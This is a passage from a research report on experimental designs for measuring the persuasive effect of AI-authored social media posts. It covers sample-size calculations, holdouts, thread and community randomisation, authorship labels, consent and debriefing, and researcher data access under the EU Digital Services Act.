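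Non-compliance raises the required sample size. If only 60% of the treatment group see the posts, the intention-to-treat effect is 60% of the full effect, and the sample has to grow by a factor of 1/0.6², or about 2.8, from 8,900 to 24,700 people per group. Drop-out raises it further. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, 40% of the official sample answered the last survey. At that rate, a team would have to enrol about 62,000 people per group.

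The same method can be used to check a published result, such as the study of X's feed algorithm by Gauthier and colleagues. Its main finding was a shift of 0.12 SD towards conservative views among people switched to the algorithmic feed, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.21 SD. Dividing the width of the interval by 3.92 gives a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 0.043 SD. Multiplying that by 2.8 gives a minimum detectable effect of 0.12 SD, about the size the study found. Two groups of 600 with no baseline information would have had a minimum detectable effect of 0.16 SD, so the first survey probably made the estimate considerably more precise.

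A study in this position can easily overstate an effect. If the true shift were 0.06 SD, the study would have had only about a 28% chance of detecting it, and the estimates that reached significance would have averaged about 0.11 SD. This doesn't make the finding wrong, but a team planning to replicate it should recruit enough people to detect a shift of 0.06 SD, about 4,400 per group before any adjustment.

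Testing whether the effects of repeated exposure add up takes even more people. In their first experiment, Baum and colleagues gave some participants two doses of partisan news on marijuana a week apart. They couldn't tell whether two doses had more effect than one, because no combination of treatments had more than 148 people. They calculate that a follow-up would need 11,028 people in three groups, or 33,083 in nine, even if the second Fox News article added as much as the first (0.139 SD). The simple rule gives about 810 per group, but only if the first article's effect hasn't faded. If half of it has, people who read two articles are only 0.07 SD ahead of those who read one, and the rule gives about 3,200 per group.

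A test of AI-authored posts could compare groups that see none, five and forty a week. That would be a better use of a sample that large than comparing one dose with two, because the larger gap would be easier to detect if the effects add up at all. The middle group would show whether the effects level off.

### Choosing what fills the slot

If a platform withholds an AI-authored post, something else takes its place on the screen, and the measured effect depends on what that is. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the same problem with their own results, which they say cannot yet be used to estimate an effect on society because nobody knows how often AI persuasion replaces other persuasion and how often it replaces nothing.

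Suppose a resident would see twenty AI-authored posts attacking the car charge in a month, each with an effect of 0.012 SD. Suppose also that human-written attacks have an effect of 0.010 SD each and that holiday photographs have none.

- If photographs replace the AI posts, the difference between the groups is 0.24 SD, and about 270 people per group are enough to detect it.
- If human-written attacks replace them, the difference is 0.04 SD, and the test needs about 9,800 people per group.

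The comparison with photographs shows whether the posts have an effect, and the comparison with human-written attacks shows whether it matters that AI wrote them. A platform deciding whether to filter AI-authored posts needs a third comparison, with the posts its ranking would have shown next, which will be a mixture. A full design would include all three replacements. The platform should also log the next-ranked post for the treatment group, so that researchers know what the AI posts replaced.

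To isolate the effect of authorship, researchers need to match the human-written and AI posts on length and number of factual claims as well as subject. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) analysed 91,000 conversations with 17 models and attributed about half of the explainable variation in persuasion to the number of factual claims the AI made. If the AI posts contain three claims each and the human posts one, the test would largely measure the effect of the extra claims. Researchers could instead leave the posts unmatched to measure their effect as people would encounter them, but they should choose between the two designs beforehand.

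### Randomising viewers, threads or communities

The simplest design is a viewer-level holdout, in which the platform withholds AI-authored posts from a random group of users. Most users in both groups would not have seen these posts anyway, so the platform can log each moment when it would have shown one to someone in the holdout, then compare only the people who saw a post with the people who would have. In the worked example, this raises the effect the test has to detect from 0.007 to 0.048 SD and cuts the sample from over 300,000 per group to 6,800. The platform would still have to search the logs of about 46,000 users per group to find those people, but would not need to survey them all. It should define the groups by the first impression or would-be impression, because seeing one post may affect whether someone sees the next.

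Accounts like Grok suit a test that randomises whole threads, since one thread can contain many requests. When a user tags the account, software decides at random whether that thread gets an AI reply, and researchers then survey people who scrolled to the place where the reply was or would have been. A typical Grok reply had about 20 views in late 2025, so if 5% of viewers answered a survey, each thread would supply about one respondent, and detecting an effect of 0.12 SD would need about 1,090 threads per group. That would be a small part of a month's requests on X. The platform could exclude threads where the reply would correct a dangerous falsehood.

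Neither version measures effects that pass between users or change what a whole group regards as normal. To measure those, researchers have to randomise whole communities, such as Reddit forums or the clusters of connected users that Kuaishou uses. Because people in the same community resemble each other, the required sample is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of people surveyed per community and ρ is the share of the variation in answers that lies between communities.

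With ρ at 0.02 and 50 people surveyed in each community, detecting an effect of 0.12 SD takes about 2,200 people in 44 communities per group. Surveying 500 people in each community would still take about 12,000 people in 24 communities per group. Recruiting more communities is therefore better than surveying more people in each one.

Removing covert AI personas from communities raises fewer objections than planting them, which would repeat the worst feature of the Zurich experiment on Reddit. A platform that develops better software for detecting covert AI accounts could introduce it in randomly chosen communities first and in the rest two months later. Comparing people's views in the two groups just before the second rollout would show how the personas had affected those views, at least to the extent that two months without them can undo the effect.

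### The same text under three labels

Researchers can separate the effect of AI's words from the effect of knowing that AI wrote them by showing three groups the same text, labelled as human-written for one, labelled as AI-written for another, and unlabelled for the third. Including both the human-labelled and unlabelled groups in one experiment would also help explain why studies of labels disagree about engagement. Correcting for the three comparisons between groups raises the sample needed per group by about a third.

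This design requires deceiving participants, because one of the two labels must be false. Researchers can avoid this by using text that a person drafted and a model edited, so that "written by a resident" and "written with AI" are both true, though incomplete. The results would then apply to mixed authorship, and the effect might be smaller than for text that AI wrote alone. Researchers who need the stronger contrast should use consenting volunteers and correct the false label as soon as they have measured the outcomes. They can't correct it that early if they need to survey the same people again a month later, so the label test and the follow-up are hard to combine in one experiment.

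### What to measure, and when

The report's running example needs at least four kinds of outcome measure. For belief, the researchers would ask participants whether the car charge applies to bicycles and how strongly they support the charge. For perceived majority opinion, they would ask how many of 100 residents oppose it, and compare the answers with a proper poll. They would measure engagement from the logs. For behaviour off the platform, they could give each group its own link to a real petition and count the signatures, without having to ask participants whether they signed. They should name one primary measure of each kind in advance.

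Asking these questions inside the feed spreads out the work of answering them. Stray and colleagues put one survey question a week, chosen at random from five, into participants' feeds. Answering while scrolling is closer to ordinary use than filling in a long questionnaire, but a question about cyclists may also draw attention to the posts about cyclists.

Behaviour needs its own test, because people may agree with a message and do nothing, or act without changing their general views. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) claims an effect on behaviour in its title. Tests of behaviour can need large samples. If half of each group would vote anyway, detecting a change of one percentage point in turnout takes about 39,000 people per group.

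The team should survey people when the posts stop and again at least four weeks later. If the effect has fallen from 0.12 to 0.06 SD by the second survey and 60% of people answer it, the team needs about 7,300 recruits per group, compared with 1,090 for the first survey alone. A team that can recruit only 1,090 per group can measure whether beliefs changed but probably not whether the change lasted, and it should say so in its plan.

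Careful recruitment reduces the sample a test needs. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) describes a field experiment that encouraged young Americans to follow five progressive-minded creators for four and a half months around the 2024 election. The researchers screened out the 14.3% of people who did not use Instagram, TikTok or YouTube more than two days a week, the 1.2% who gave no account name, and the 12.0% who failed attention checks. If screening like this raised the share who see the posts from 60% to 75%, it would cut the required sample by 36%. Screening also narrows the population that the result describes.

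A team should also decide beforehand what it will conclude if it finds no effect. In an equivalence test, it chooses the smallest effect that would matter, say 0.03 SD, and concludes that the effect is negligible only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.03 and 0.03. If the true effect is zero, the team needs about 17.1/0.03², or 19,000 people per group, to have an 80% chance of reaching that conclusion. This is slightly more than it needs to detect an effect of 0.03 SD.

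### Consent and debriefing

Withholding AI-authored posts exposes nobody to anything new, so a platform might reasonably run a holdout under a general notice that it tests its feed, as long as it asks separately before surveying people. Inserting posts requires each participant's consent. The consent form could tell every group that some posts in the study may come from AI and may contain claims the researchers will later correct. This reveals less than it seems to, because many users already suspect that their feeds contain AI text. The groups remain comparable because everyone reads the same form.

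People who never joined the study also need protection. *Open Platform Field Experiments* describes a Bluesky design for testing misinformation labels, in which a modified app only simulates reposts of false posts, so only the participant sees them. Outsiders can't see participants' new posts either. The paper notes that this makes the experiment less realistic. In a test of AI-authored posts, it would also remove the effects that pass between users, which a community-level test is meant to measure.

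At debriefing, researchers should list the inserted posts, identify the ones AI wrote, correct every false claim, and let participants withdraw their data. Participants due to take a follow-up survey would have to wait until after it to be debriefed, so a long study should avoid false claims that could hurt someone in the meantime, such as medical ones.

### Who could run it

| Version | Platform | AI developer | Outside researchers |
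|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer-level holdout | Yes | Only on a platform it owns | Only for volunteers, through a browser extension or their own feed |
| Random AI replies in threads | Yes, for its own account | Yes, for an account it runs on someone else's platform | With their own labelled bot, if moderators agree |
| Communities | Yes | No | Only communities that agree |
| Three labels | Yes | In surveys | In surveys, or on an open platform |

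Platforms could run all four, and they alone hold complete records of who saw what. Perplexity, an AI developer with an account on X, could decide at random which requests to answer, but it couldn't see who had read the thread. Developers do hold exact records of the text their models wrote, as OpenAI's investigations show, and could help a platform identify AI-authored posts without relying on a detector. If a detector finds only 80% of the posts, the other 20% stay in the holdout group's feeds and the sample has to be about 1.6 times as large. Matching posts against a developer's records would reduce the number missed, but only for that company's models, and the developer would have to search its users' private output.

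Bluesky offers outsiders the most control. Its design separates the network from the software that displays it, so a researcher can replace the app, the feed algorithm or the labelling service and leave the participants' accounts and friends unchanged. *Open Platform Field Experiments* sets out the steps for its test of misinformation labels, and a team could adapt them to AI-authored posts:

1. Calculate the sample size, obtain ethical approval and register the plan.
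2. Copy Bluesky's public app code and change it to show labels according to each participant's group, and to record impressions, clicks and time spent on each post.
3. Replace Bluesky's branding and analytics, as its rules require.
4. Build a labelling service that reads the public stream of posts and marks the relevant ones, which here would be those by AI.
5. Recruit participants, take consent, run a baseline survey and help people install the app.
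6. Collect likes, follows and replies from Bluesky's public data, and exposure from the app.

This setup suits the label test well because the same post can appear labelled in one group and unlabelled in another, and a custom feed could run the holdout. The paper rates such experiments high for realism but low for isolating users from one another and for ease of use, based on its researchers' judgement. Recruits who have never used Bluesky would be poor stand-ins for its regular users. Participants could also open the ordinary Bluesky app and see what the experiment had withheld, so the team would have to ask them about that or estimate it from public activity that the team's own app did not record.

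### Asking the platforms for data

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, gives researchers another route. It requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to share non-public data with approved researchers who study "systemic risks", which include effects on elections. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050*, which sets the rules for this sharing, came into force in October 2025. It mentions individual histories of the content people saw, data on recommendations and the results of A/B tests, which are a platform's own randomised comparisons. A researcher could therefore ask X or TikTok for the results of a holdout that the company had already run. The regulation concerns data sharing, so it offers no obvious way to make a company run a new one.

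Exposure histories would still be valuable because they would let a team measure the first two terms of the formula instead of guessing them. The team could also combine the histories with its own surveys if the access terms allowed it.

National regulators had received 49 applications for vetted-researcher access to platform data by 19 May 2026, some of them about AI features, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research* (Bruns, 2026) reports, from a conference talk by Katrin Weller, that none had succeeded by mid-September. Applicants must show that they are free of commercial interests, meet security standards and cannot get the data elsewhere. They must apply separately for each platform, but they do not have to be based in the EU.

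DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) is a team's account of requesting TikTok data on the day the application portal opened. The team waited about 80 working days to learn that it had failed five of seven criteria, including proof of its independence and of its data security. Two of its members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, so inexperience with the rules explains little. A team planning a study around an election should probably apply more than a year ahead.

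The European Commission added Reddit and ChatGPT to its list of very large services in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), and they have until the end of December to meet the extra duties (Telecompaper, *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*). In July, the Commission accepted a plan for X to give researchers data, which X has until about mid-January 2027 to carry out (Executive Digest, 2026, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*). In Britain, a taskforce on access to platform data found that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

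### What companies report now

The same EU law requires the largest platforms to publish yearly assessments of the risks they pose. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) searched this year's reports and found that companies that mostly treated AI as an emerging threat in 2025 now discuss it under every kind of harm. X acknowledged that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but mostly treated this as a problem with images made elsewhere. AliExpress, the Chinese marketplace, wrote that AI had made fake reviews harder to detect.

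The clearest number comes from TikTok, which labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated between April 2025 and March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir could not tell whether that was all the AI-generated video on the platform. Even a complete count would measure supply, which is not one of the four terms in the formula. To estimate exposure, researchers would also need TikTok to report how many views those videos received and how those views were spread across users.

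OpenAI rates how far content spread in its reports on covert campaigns. It has also used a downloaded copy of r/ChangeMyView to test how convincing its models' arguments were to readers outside a live feed. The reports provide evidence about reach, and the test provides evidence about the effect per message. But they cover different texts and different readers, so multiplying the two results would not give a population effect.

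A platform could publish much better figures at modest cost. It could keep a standing holdout of 1% of its users, survey a sample from the holdout and from everyone else each quarter, and report the share of impressions that came from AI-authored posts, both overall and for the most exposed 1% of users. It would also need to publish its detector's error rates. On a platform with 50 million users in a country, the holdout would contain 500,000 people. If 4% of them answered a survey, the 20,000 respondents would be enough to detect an effect of about 0.03 SD, even without a baseline survey.
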